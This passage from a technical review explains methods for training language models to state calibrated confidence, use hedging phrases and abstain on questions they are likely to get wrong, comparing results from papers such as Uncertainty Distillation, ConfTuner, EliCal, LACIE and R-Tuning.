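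The self-evaluation score was an obvious candidate in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues obtained reasonably calibrated scores from large models with examples in the prompt. It takes little compute, but any systematic error in the model's judgement of its answers carries over into the targets. Small models may also have little ability to judge their answers. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, tested the score on two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and measured AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance level.

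Right/wrong labels can teach a model accurate confidence even though a lucky guess gets 100%, because their errors cancel over many questions. If a model is right on 30% of the obscure geography questions it treats as similar, 30% of their labels will be 100% and the rest 0%, so a training method that averages over them will arrive at 30%. Agreement errs in one direction when a model is overconfident, so averaging over more questions doesn't remove the error.

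The same choice arises when the model doesn't write a number. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which a model picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. One scoring method compares the pick with the correctness of the two answers, and the other compares it with agreement among samples.

### Correcting agreement on held-out questions

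If agreement is usually too high, an experimenter can measure by how much and lower the targets by that amount. This requires a set of questions with known answers that were held out of the model's training. The simplest correction is binning, which groups the held-out answers into bins by agreement and replaces each agreement value with the accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression avoids choosing the bins in advance by finding the function with the lowest squared error on the outcomes that never assigns a lower probability to higher agreement.

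Suppose the held-out answers have agreement of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, in equal numbers, and their accuracies are 10%, 50%, 40%, 60% and 85%. Isotonic regression doesn't let the target fall as agreement rises, so it merges the groups with 50% and 40% accuracy and gives both a target of 45%. "Sydney", with agreement of 60%, now gets a target of 45%. "Canberra", with agreement of 30%, is halfway between two measured values, and interpolation gives it about 28%. The targets are lower on average, but the wrong answer still has the higher one because the correction uses only how often the model is right at each level of agreement, not any facts about Australia.

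Hager and colleagues built their method, uncertainty distillation, on this correction. They used Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, and two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations. The procedure for each model and dataset was:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, and count answers that differ only in punctuation or capitals as the same.
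2. Fit an isotonic regression from each answer's share of the samples to whether it was right.
3. Sort the corrected probabilities into five equal bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
4. Fine-tune the model on its own answers, each with the phrase for its band. Right answers always go in, along with at most one wrong answer per question.

For the Australian question, the training set would contain "Canberra" with low confidence and perhaps "Sydney" with medium confidence. After training, the model writes an answer and a confidence phrase in one pass, without further sampling. The table lists the AUROC of this stated confidence alongside that of other measures.

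| Source of confidence | MMLU, Ministral | MMLU, Llama | SocialIQA, Ministral | SocialIQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distillation | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.632 | 0.784 |
| Variation in meaning among 20 samples | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.603 | 0.601 |
| Average token probability, corrected | 0.627 | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.531 |
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| Self-evaluation score | 0.471 | 0.550 | 0.491 | 0.505 |

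The models' stated confidence was clearly better after training than when they were only prompted for it. Before training, Llama's SocialIQA answers were right 68% of the time in the lowest confidence band and 65% in the highest. The advantage over the other measures is harder to judge, because the researchers sorted continuous scores into five bands too, which creates ties and can lower a measure's AUROC. They didn't report ECE because the five phrases have no agreed numerical values.

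Without the correction, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.680 instead of 0.784. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so the gain probably comes from the next step, grouping answers into bands. If uncorrected agreement is mostly above 80%, most answers fall into the top band and the model has little to learn from, whereas corrected values spread over more of the scale. The correction made almost no difference on two smaller models whose agreement was already well calibrated.

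Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers risks teaching it to give them. The researchers measured this on T5-Large, an older Google model that they had taught to follow instructions. Including up to three wrong answers per question in the training set lowered its accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7% and raised its AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757. They describe the loss on the larger models as small, but Llama got 53.2% of MMLU questions right after training, compared with 61.3% when the researchers only prompted it for an answer and a confidence. A smaller T5 model, tested on questions about short passages, got 71.1% right, compared with 81.1% without confidence training. A user who can discard doubtful answers may accept this loss of accuracy. Llama's MMLU answers in the top two confidence bands were right 75.9% of the time, but the published tables don't show what share of its answers fell in those bands.

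The held-out questions must also be new to the model. FLAN-T5, another Google model, had already been trained on the calibration questions, and its plain token probabilities beat uncertainty distillation (0.892 against 0.873). Few experimenters can be sure which public questions a commercial model has been trained on.

Sampling takes most of the compute. For SocialIQA it took 350 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, while fine-tuning either model took three hours on two of them. This benefits users because the sampling and fine-tuning are done once, before anyone asks a question. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, also sample in advance, but they use the sampled answers to train a separate small model, which predicts the distribution of the answers' meanings before the main model has answered.

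A precursor to uncertainty distillation, *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, was presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. It outlines the same steps of initial estimate, correction on held-out data and fine-tuning. Its preliminary experiments compared several ways of writing the confidence in the training examples. They used one small model, whose stated confidence on new questions correlated with its error rate.

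### Learning from right and wrong answers directly

Right/wrong labels would avoid the sampling and bias that come with using agreement, but they don't work well with ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a type of question, and its training examples say "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. Ordinary training makes each token as probable as it was in the examples, so the model would give "100%" a probability of 0.7 and "0%" a probability of 0.3. Under greedy decoding, it would write "100%" every time.

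*ConfTuner* changes the training penalty instead of the labels. After the model has answered, the method reads off the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each permitted confidence value $c_i$ (for percentages, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1. With $y$ again standing for the outcome, the penalty is the average Brier score over everything the model might have written:

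$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - y)^2$$

For example, suppose the model can state only "20%" or "80%", and currently gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.49. If the answer is right, it is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19. Training the model to reduce this penalty shifts probability toward "20%" when the answer is wrong and toward "80%" when it is right.

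Now suppose answers of this kind are right 30% of the time. Writing "20%" costs 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22 on average, and writing "80%" costs 0.46. Any mixture of the two costs something in between, so the model does best by always writing "20%", the permitted value nearest to 30%. Nobody told it that 30% was the right figure. The general case follows from the one-line proof for the Brier score. If $p$ is the true probability of being right, the expected penalty is

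$$p(1-p) + \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - p)^2$$

The model can reduce only the second term, which is smallest when all the probability is on the value closest to $p$. Splitting the probability between "0%" and "100%" would lead to a large penalty, even if the average were correct. Unlike the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty also depends on how far apart two percentages are.

For the Australian question, the method would take one answer, probably "Sydney", mark it wrong and lower the stated confidence. ConfTuner's claim to need no "proxy confidence estimates" is fair, but it still needs an answer key and a way to grade answers against it. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers on HotpotQA, the training set, so any grading mistakes carried over into the labels.

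ConfTuner needs little training data. Its training used one answer to each of 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four processors. SaySelf, a 2024 method that estimates confidence from the consistency of a model's responses, used 90,000 questions with a hundred samples each. The researchers tested ConfTuner on HotpotQA and four other question sets, and the table gives averages over all five.

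| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

On HotpotQA itself, Llama's ECE dropped from 0.480 to 0.041. Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, and it answered 29% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must still have averaged about 70%. The proof concerns the lowest possible penalty, which a short training run may not reach. The researchers acknowledge this when they list data, model architecture and optimization as further influences on calibration.

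The results on unfamiliar questions are also uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's ECE hardly changed (0.131 before training, 0.130 after). Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, where the reasoning steps are implicit in the question, stayed close to chance at 0.51. Training Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA improved its ECE on GSM8K from 0.128 to 0.075, but worsened it on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231. A model evidently learns something from the labels about its accuracy in one field, but this carries over only partly to others.

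Because the penalty applies to the confidence tokens, the model isn't rewarded for reproducing wrong answers, unlike in uncertainty distillation. Llama's accuracy still fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, while Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA was almost unchanged.

Another experiment bears on whether the confidence target should be set per question or per answer. The researchers had the trained Llama state its confidence before answering instead of after. Its average AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643 and its ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177. A model that has already written "Sydney" can base its confidence on that answer, but a success rate for the whole question doesn't reflect which answer the model gave. The comparison slightly favours answering first, though, because Llama was trained in that order.

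### Many ungraded questions, then a few graded ones

Ni and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy of graded answers while using agreement to reduce the number of grades needed. They argue that other methods use grading both to teach a model to express some internal sense of confidence and to adjust the level of confidence it states. If agreement can teach the model to express its confidence, a small number of grades should be enough to adjust the level.

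Their method, EliCal, attaches a small output layer to the model, which takes the internal state at the last token of the question as input and outputs a number. Training adjusts only this layer and some small additions to the existing layers, leaving the original parameters fixed to protect the model's ability to answer. Stage 1 uses about 560,000 questions from five datasets, and the target for each is the agreement among twenty sampled answers. Stage 2 continues with as few as 1,000 graded questions, and the target becomes the success rate. Both stages penalize the squared difference between output and target. The Australian question would have a target of 60% in stage 1 and, if it were among the graded questions, 30% in stage 2.

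The output comes before the answer and the model never writes it, so it is not stated confidence in the usual sense. The experiments still test the signals well because they hold everything else constant. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the five training datasets and over five new ones.

| Training signal | Graded questions | Training datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
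| No training; agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Agreement only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Success rate only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, then success rate | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Success rate only | about 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |
| Agreement, then success rate | about 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

A model trained on agreement alone predicted correctness almost as well as agreement did, without needing to sample multiple answers when used. Adding 1,000 graded questions raised its AUROC by 13 points on the training datasets. Training on the same 1,000 questions without stage 1 gave a much weaker result. Ni and colleagues say that EliCal achieves about 98% of the best performance with 0.18% of the grades. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, it is fairer to compare improvements over chance. By that measure, EliCal achieves about 95% of the best improvement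 on the training datasets, which is still high for so few grades.

The new datasets were similar to the old ones, since most of the questions in both came from Wikipedia and asked for a short free-form answer. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, was a harder test, and the two-stage method still did better on it than training on success rates alone, even when both methods had all 560,000 grades. This is some evidence that a model learns something more general from agreement than the patterns of particular datasets.

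Stage 1's contribution is less clear. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where agreement was almost uninformative, the model trained only on agreement had an AUROC of 0.54. After further training on the thousand graded questions, it reached 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the model trained on the same grades without stage 1. Stage 1 apparently helped even though its targets were poor. Perhaps it trains the added parameters to extract information about difficulty from the model's internal state, and the grades then determine how the model uses that information.

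Parts of the method also require a lot of computation. Sampling twenty answers to each of 560,000 questions produces more than 11 million answers per model, and a 32-billion-parameter model had to compare each one with the greedy answer. In stage 2, each "graded question" has twenty graded answers, although they need only one entry in the answer key.

Fewer samples would probably have been enough. The researchers repeated the experiment with only two samples per question, so every target was 0%, 50% or 100%. Agreement measured directly became a worse guide, with its AUROC falling from 0.736 to 0.680. But the model trained on these rough targets scored 0.707, better than the targets themselves, and after the thousand graded questions it reached 0.844, the same as with twenty samples. For the Australian question, two samples could easily both be "Sydney" and set the target at 100%. Random errors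 of this kind largely cancel over half a million questions, but errors from the model repeatedly giving the same wrong answer do not, and an answer key was needed to correct for them.

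## Training models to use uncertainty phrases

The five labels that Hager and colleagues used, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", are easy to score but sound stilted in conversation. People are more likely to write "probably" or "I doubt it". To train a model to use phrases like these, an experimenter needs a rule for turning a probability into words and a standard for judging whether the words were right.

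An early system chose the wording outside the model. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, worked with BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot for casual conversation. BlenderBot answered only 4.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly but sounded confident in 29% of its answers, and just 13.7% of those confident answers were correct.

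The researchers trained a small predictor on 50,000 of BlenderBot's answers, marked right or wrong, to estimate the probability that a new answer was right. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to rewrite an answer in a requested style without changing its content. If the predicted probability was above 0.375, the system asked for a confident style, and otherwise for a doubtful one. "A garron is a type of lizard" became "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard". (A garron is a small horse.)

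The share of confident answers that were right rose to 38.9%, mostly because the chatbot sounded sure much less often, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Of 3,793 test answers, 1,062 were confident before the change and 72 after it. Confident wrong answers fell from about 917 to 44, but confident right answers also fell, from about 145 to 28, so the chatbot now hedged most of its right answers. That is probably a good trade for a model with 5% accuracy, but it would be a poor one for a model that is usually right.

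The predictor had an ECE of 0.018, but always predicting 5% would also give an ECE near zero. Its logarithmic score was 0.165, better than the score of about 0.19 for that constant prediction, so it did learn something about individual questions. A separate model given only the words, with no access to BlenderBot's internal state, did equally well.

### From a probability to a phrase

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, trained a single model to give both the answer and the phrase. They used two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, each before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The datasets were TriviaQA and the unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a set based on real search queries. The procedure was:

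1. Sample four answers to each training question and obtain the model's self-evaluation score for each one.
2. Correct the scores by isotonic regression, fitted on held-out questions with known answers (2,000 for TriviaQA and 1,000 for AmbigQA).
3. Look up the corrected score in a table of phrases.
4. Add the phrase to the answer and fine-tune the same model on the result, with a limit on the number of examples per row of the table so that no phrase dominates.

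The table came from a survey in which people matched phrases with probabilities. To score the trained model, the researchers converted each phrase back into the midpoint of its range.

| Corrected score | Phrases | Value when scored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | certain | 100% |
| 87–99% | almost certain, highly likely | 93% |
| 75–86% | very good chance, likely | 80.5% |
| 63–74% | I believe, probably, probable | 68.5% |
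| 40–62% | chances are about even | 51% |
| 18–39% | I doubt, unlikely | 28.5% |
| 2–17% | little chance, chances are slight, improbable, highly unlikely | 9.5% |
| 0–1% | impossible | 0.5% |

If the corrected score for "Sydney" were 45%, for example, the training example would say that the chances are about even.

Replacing a number with one of eight levels loses little information. Stating *q* when the true probability is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier penalty, as proved earlier. No score in the table is more than 11 percentage points from its row's midpoint, so the conversion adds at most about 0.012. This assumes that the reader gives the phrases the same values as the table.

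Chaudhry and colleagues report that the trained models' phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the same datasets, at both model sizes and in both base models and assistants. Before correction with isotonic regression, the self-evaluation scores were better calibrated in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and better in the base models than in the assistants. The correction largely removed the calibration error in all of them. Excluding wrong answers from the training examples made no significant difference, so the researchers kept them.

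The test used the same table as the training, so it shows only that the models learned to choose the phrases the table prescribes, not that people understood them correctly. The researchers measured only ECE and the Brier score, not AUROC, so they didn't separately test how well the phrases ranked right answers above wrong ones.

The method failed on a third dataset, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The self-evaluation scores were poorly calibrated there. Isotonic regression helped somewhat, but the researchers considered the corrected scores too poor to use as targets and left the dataset out of fine-tuning. They had only 100 questions for fitting the correction, but a larger set might not have been enough. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to rate it as true, and isotonic regression can't separate misconceptions from facts that have the same score.

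### Before, after or inside the answer

The researchers compared putting the uncertainty phrase before the answer, after it, and inside it. To put it inside, they prompted a language model to rewrite the original answer, as in "There is a very good chance that it is sulphur". Calibration error was lowest when the phrase came after the answer.

Their explanation is that a phrase at the end can't affect the answer, because the model has already written it. If the model begins with "It is unlikely that the capital is", it states its confidence before choosing a city, and those words change the probability of each city. *ConfTuner*'s percentages were also better calibrated when the model answered first. A later study that judged phrases by a different standard found the reverse.

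### Matching the model's own variability

So far, a phrase has counted as right if the answers that carry it are correct at the corresponding rate. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed comparing it with the model's own behaviour instead. If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, each answer should sound doubtful. For an answer that makes a single claim, they define

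$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |D - C|, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\text{sampled answers that contradict the claim}}{\text{all sampled answers}}$$

Here *D* is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. *C* is close to what previous sections called agreement, but it counts contradictions instead of differences in meaning. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" don't mean the same thing as a birthplace, but they don't contradict each other, so neither lowers the confidence in the other. In the experiments, another language model, Gemini Ultra, estimated *D* and looked for contradictions among 20 sampled answers.

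A model that is consistent on most questions can get a high average faithfulness by always sounding certain. The researchers therefore group answers by *C* into ten bins and weight the bins equally. Always sounding certain then scores 0.5, because *D* = 1 makes faithfulness equal to *C*, and evenly spread values of *C* average 0.5. Random hedging also scores 0.5.

They tested five models from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When prompted to hedge, they sometimes did, but often on the wrong answers. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and adding worked examples to that prompt lowered it to 0.53. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, found that models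 still largely failed to match their wording to their uncertainty.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning to train models to state their uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, calculated *C* for each answer from the other samples, and added the phrase assigned to that value in a nine-level table. One version appended a short sentence such as "It is likely", and another had a separate model rewrite the answer to include the phrase. Like other training on agreement, this method needs no answer key.

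The table gives the faithfulness scores for three small open models. Every row except the second uses the ordinary prompt. The last two columns use other datasets to test the effect of training on PopQA.

| Version | OLMo2 7B, PopQA | Tülu3 8B, PopQA | OLMo2 13B, PopQA | OLMo2 13B, Natural Questions | OLMo2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
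| No training, prompt asks for hedges | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, phrase after the answer | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, phrase inside the answer | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For OLMo2 13B on PopQA, the average gap between wording and consistency fell from 48 points to 22. The improvement carried over almost completely to the other two datasets. Accuracy fell slightly when the uncertainty phrases were inside the answer, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions. The model's mix of answers to each question changed little, which was a goal of the method.

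Phrases inside the answer worked better than phrases after it in every column, the opposite of what Chaudhry and colleagues found. Eikema and colleagues suggest that a phrase within a sentence reads more naturally and is therefore easier to learn. Another possible cause is that either the model or the judge may have handled some of the end phrases badly. In Eikema and colleagues' error analysis, about 72% of the 196 answers with the phrase at the end that scored below 0.5 ended in "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible", which reads oddly after a flat assertion. The two studies also used different models, phrases and scores, so the best position for a phrase is still unclear.

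A more serious problem is that the table assigns "impossible" to any confidence up to 10%. "Impossible" or "almost impossible" appeared in 54% of the 13B model's PopQA answers with the phrase inside. Suppose a model names ten different directors in ten attempts. Each name contradicts the other nine, so the model is trained to say it is impossible that the person it names directed the film. But the model doesn't know who directed it and has no reason to rule anyone out. The wording gets a good score because it matches a low value of *C*, but a reader would take it as a denial.

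### Consistent and wrong

The two standards conflict most clearly when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in all twenty samples, but only 30% of its equally consistent answers to similar questions are right.

| Wording | Faithfulness | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "It is certain that the capital is Sydney" (100%) | 1 | 0.70 |
| "I doubt that the capital is Sydney" (28.5%) | 0.285 | 0.21 |

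No wording both describes the model's behaviour well and gives the reader a good estimate of the risk of error. The certain wording describes the behaviour perfectly, but 70% of such answers are wrong. The doubtful wording gives a good estimate of the risk, although nothing in the model's answers suggests doubt.

Yona and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model trained on conspiracy theories firmly repeats a falsehood. They argue that a hedge would misrepresent the model's internal confidence, which echoes Lin and colleagues' definition of honesty. They also object to calibration on practical grounds. If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, calibration requires it to hedge them all equally, which makes the hedges useless. A model's consistency, by contrast, can always be measured.

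But consistency helps a reader only if it correlates with accuracy. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, the two were closely correlated on TriviaQA but hardly at all on 2WikiMultihopQA, so a perfectly faithful version of their model would give readers good guidance on the first dataset and almost none on the second. Eikema and colleagues accept that a model trained with their method can still be confidently wrong. They leave accuracy to earlier training or to additions such as document search, and treat fine-tuning only as a way to communicate what the model already represents.

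Someone who asks for the capital of Australia usually wants to know how far to trust the answer, so calibration seems the better standard for ordinary use. Faithfulness is more useful to a developer, because a confident answer of "Sydney" can reveal that the model has learned a misconception.

### How differently people read the same phrase

Each standard depends on a table that gives each phrase a value, and the two tables differ. Chaudhry and colleagues took theirs from a survey, and Eikema and colleagues based theirs on a meta-analysis of earlier studies of how people interpret such phrases.

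| Phrase | Chaudhry and colleagues | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| certain | 100% | above 90% |
| likely | 75–86% | 55–70% |
| unlikely | 18–39% | 20–30% |
| impossible | 0–1% | 0–10% |

The two ranges for "likely" don't overlap, and their midpoints are 18 points apart. If a model learned the word from the first table and a reader understood it as in the second, the reader would put the probability that an answer is correct 18 points too low, even if the training worked perfectly.

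Averages also hide disagreement among readers. In the experiment by Mielke and colleagues, three people labeled how confident each of BlenderBot's answers sounded, choosing from "admits not knowing", "uncertain", "confident" and "off-topic". All three chose the same label for only 43.6% of the answers, but they agreed for 94% of them on whether the answer was right. Many of the disagreements were probably about answers such as "I don't know, but I know that…", which fit two categories. Readers had less trouble separating confident answers from the rest.

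This variation matters even when the average reading is exactly right. Let *r* be the probability that a reader takes from a phrase, with average *m* across readers, and let *p* be the true probability. The readers' expected Brier penalty is then

$$p(1-p) + (m-p)^2 + \text{Var}(r)$$

If half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 80%, and such answers are right 70% of the time, the middle term is zero but the last term adds 0.01. That is nearly as much as the largest rounding error in the table of eight levels. A number such as "70%" avoids most of this loss. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2025) accounts for this variation by representing a phrase such as "maybe" as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single value. It adapts measures of calibration to these distributions and applies them to radiologists and language models.

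Models can learn different sets of phrases. When Eikema and colleagues replaced their nine phrases with others, from "highly improbable" to "definite", faithfulness rose from 0.78 to 0.80. It was also 0.80 when the training examples switched between the two sets at random. But the judge had instructions that matched the phrases in use, which a human reader would not have. The researchers suggest that future work adapt a model's phrases to how each user understands them.

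### Training for a listener

Another approach judges a phrase by what a reader concludes from it, instead of using a table. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a "speaker" model using a "listener", a second language model that accepted or rejected the speaker's answers. Training can therefore cover signals that a phrase table leaves out, such as an authoritative tone, supporting details, or an invented memory of seeing a film in the cinema.

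The researchers took 10,000 TriviaQA questions and sampled ten responses to each. Before showing a response to the listener, they removed the answer itself, so that the listener would judge how convincing the response sounded and not use its own knowledge. They then ranked the outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

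The training data consisted of pairs of differently ranked responses to the same question. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

This ranking favours caution, but it gives little reason to express intermediate levels of confidence. To see why, assign the outcomes values of 1, *b* and 0, where *b* is between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, a convincing response earns *p* on average and an unconvincing one earns *pb* + (1 − *p*). Sounding convincing is better when

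$$p > \frac{1}{2-b}$$

With *b* = 0.5 the cut-off is 2/3, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right should sound just as convincing as one with a 99% chance. The reader learns whether to accept the answer at a fixed level of risk, but someone with more at stake would need a finer distinction.

After training, the listener's probability of acceptance separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Its AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 points across Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and calibration error fell by 7.8 points. The same listener had supplied the training data, so the test with people is more convincing. On 100 TriviaQA questions, human annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. Training on TriviaQA also raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA by 28 points. Part of this gain may come from the trained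 models declining to answer more often when they were likely to be wrong.

For the Australian question, the method would favour whichever version of "Sydney" the listener rejected, even if the model answered "Sydney" every time. It would also favour a convincing "Canberra", even if the model answered "Canberra" in only three of ten samples.

The trained models hedged more when uncertain, and gave more detail and sounded more authoritative when they were right. But detail is a risky signal because the procedure checks only the short final answer, so it doesn't penalize invented details that support a right answer. A confident style can also encourage invention. When asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, the doubtful and confident versions of BlenderBot both wrongly said eight, and the confident version also named Johnny Depp as one of them.

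*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of training for a reader to longer texts. The reader sees a passage with several claims and then forecasts the answers to related questions. The text is well calibrated if it leads to well-calibrated forecasts. Because a forecast is a probability rather than a decision to accept or reject, this standard can reward a model for distinguishing "probably" from "almost certainly".

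Collecting human forecasts throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers used simulated ones and kept human readers for the evaluation. The trained model improved the calibration of people's forecasts, and its accuracy was similar to or better than that of strong models fine-tuned for factual accuracy with reinforcement learning. The improvement carried over to scientific questions. The model's claims were also calibrated throughout biographies, which it had not been trained to write, though the readers in that test were simulated. Band and colleagues compared the simulated forecasts used in their evaluations with those of crowdworkers and found agreement. This check is essential because a model trained on simulated readers learns what a phrase means to them, and people may read it differently.

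## Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know"

A number or a hedge still leaves the reader with an answer. A model can also withhold the answer when it is likely to be wrong, and since 2023 several groups have trained models to do this with supervised fine-tuning. Their papers usually call it refusal. The methods share a recipe:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set, once or several times, and mark its answers.
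2. Use the marks to sort the questions into "known" and "unknown".
3. Write a training example for each question. A known question gets an answer. An unknown one gets an abstention such as "I don't know", or an answer followed by an expression of doubt.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

"Known" means only that the model tends to answer correctly. A model can fail to produce a fact it has learned, and it can correctly guess one it hasn't.

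### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning encourages guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning pairs every question with the right answer, even those the model could not have answered, so the training data contains no examples of saying "I don't know".

They asked the model each training question once. The training example then gave the dataset's correct answer, even if the model had answered incorrectly, followed by a question asking whether the model was sure. It ended with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. For example, a model that had answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would train on "Canberra" with the label "I am unsure".

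This design uses the whole answer key, but it has two drawbacks. The examples still teach the model to state facts it did not know, which was the original complaint. Also, "I am unsure" always follows a right answer in training, whereas in use it should mostly follow wrong ones. The model can therefore learn which questions to be unsure about, but not how to judge whether a particular answer is doubtful.

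The researchers measured the result by average precision (AP). They ranked a model's answers from most to least confident and, at each right answer, took the share of answers up to that point that were right. AP is the average of these shares. For example, if the ranked answers are right, wrong and right, AP is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, but a random one scores roughly the model's accuracy, so AP depends on accuracy as well as on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

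The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on OpenLLaMA-3B and on Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Each cell gives the AP in percent for R-Tuning, then for ordinary fine-tuning. Bold marks the cells where ordinary fine-tuning did better.

| Training data | Test questions | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | ParaRel, same subjects | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
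| ParaRel | ParaRel, new subjects | 69.41 / 68.42 | **74.61 / 78.08** | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU | MMLU, same subjects | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU | MMLU, new subjects | **24.75 / 26.08** | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |
| Five datasets | ParaRel | 69.79 / 69.62 | **77.45 / 77.91** | 77.69 / 72.67 |
| Five datasets | MMLU | **24.38 / 24.39** | **54.19 / 63.88** | **73.81 / 74.95** |
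| Five datasets | WiCE | **56.74 / 61.05** | **55.02 / 65.47** | 71.12 / 67.17 |
| Five datasets | HotpotQA | 46.54 / 36.90 | 57.57 / 41.92 | 57.99 / 44.76 |
| Five datasets | FEVER | 94.22 / 85.38 | 93.30 / 88.24 | 95.23 / 94.99 |
| Five datasets | HaluEval-QA (new) | 73.85 / 72.11 | 77.17 / 76.22 | 80.36 / 75.73 |

ParaRel consists of short factual questions, while WiCE and FEVER ask whether a passage supports a claim. R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in 2 of the 12 comparisons after training on one dataset and in 6 of the 18 after training on five. Its average over the last six rows was higher at every model size, but only slightly at 7B (69.1 against 68.9). Some of the largest gains at 13B are due in good part to a weak baseline. On new ParaRel subjects, ordinary fine-tuning scored 14 points lower at 13B than at 7B.

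The comparison also changes both the training method and the score used to rank answers. For R-Tuning, the researchers ranked answers by a combination of the answer's probability and the probability of "sure". For ordinary fine-tuning, they had only the answer's probability.

Another version replaced the answers to unknown questions with one of sixteen sentences, such as "The answer is unknown". On ParaRel's familiar subjects, the 13B model then answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 67% right. The abstaining model therefore gave right answers to only 38% of all questions (44% × 87%). However, it tended to answer questions that the model was already more likely to get right. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 79% of those questions right, compared with 42% overall.

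R-Tuning-U, an unsupervised version, sorts questions without marking any answers. It samples ten answers to each question and calculates their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

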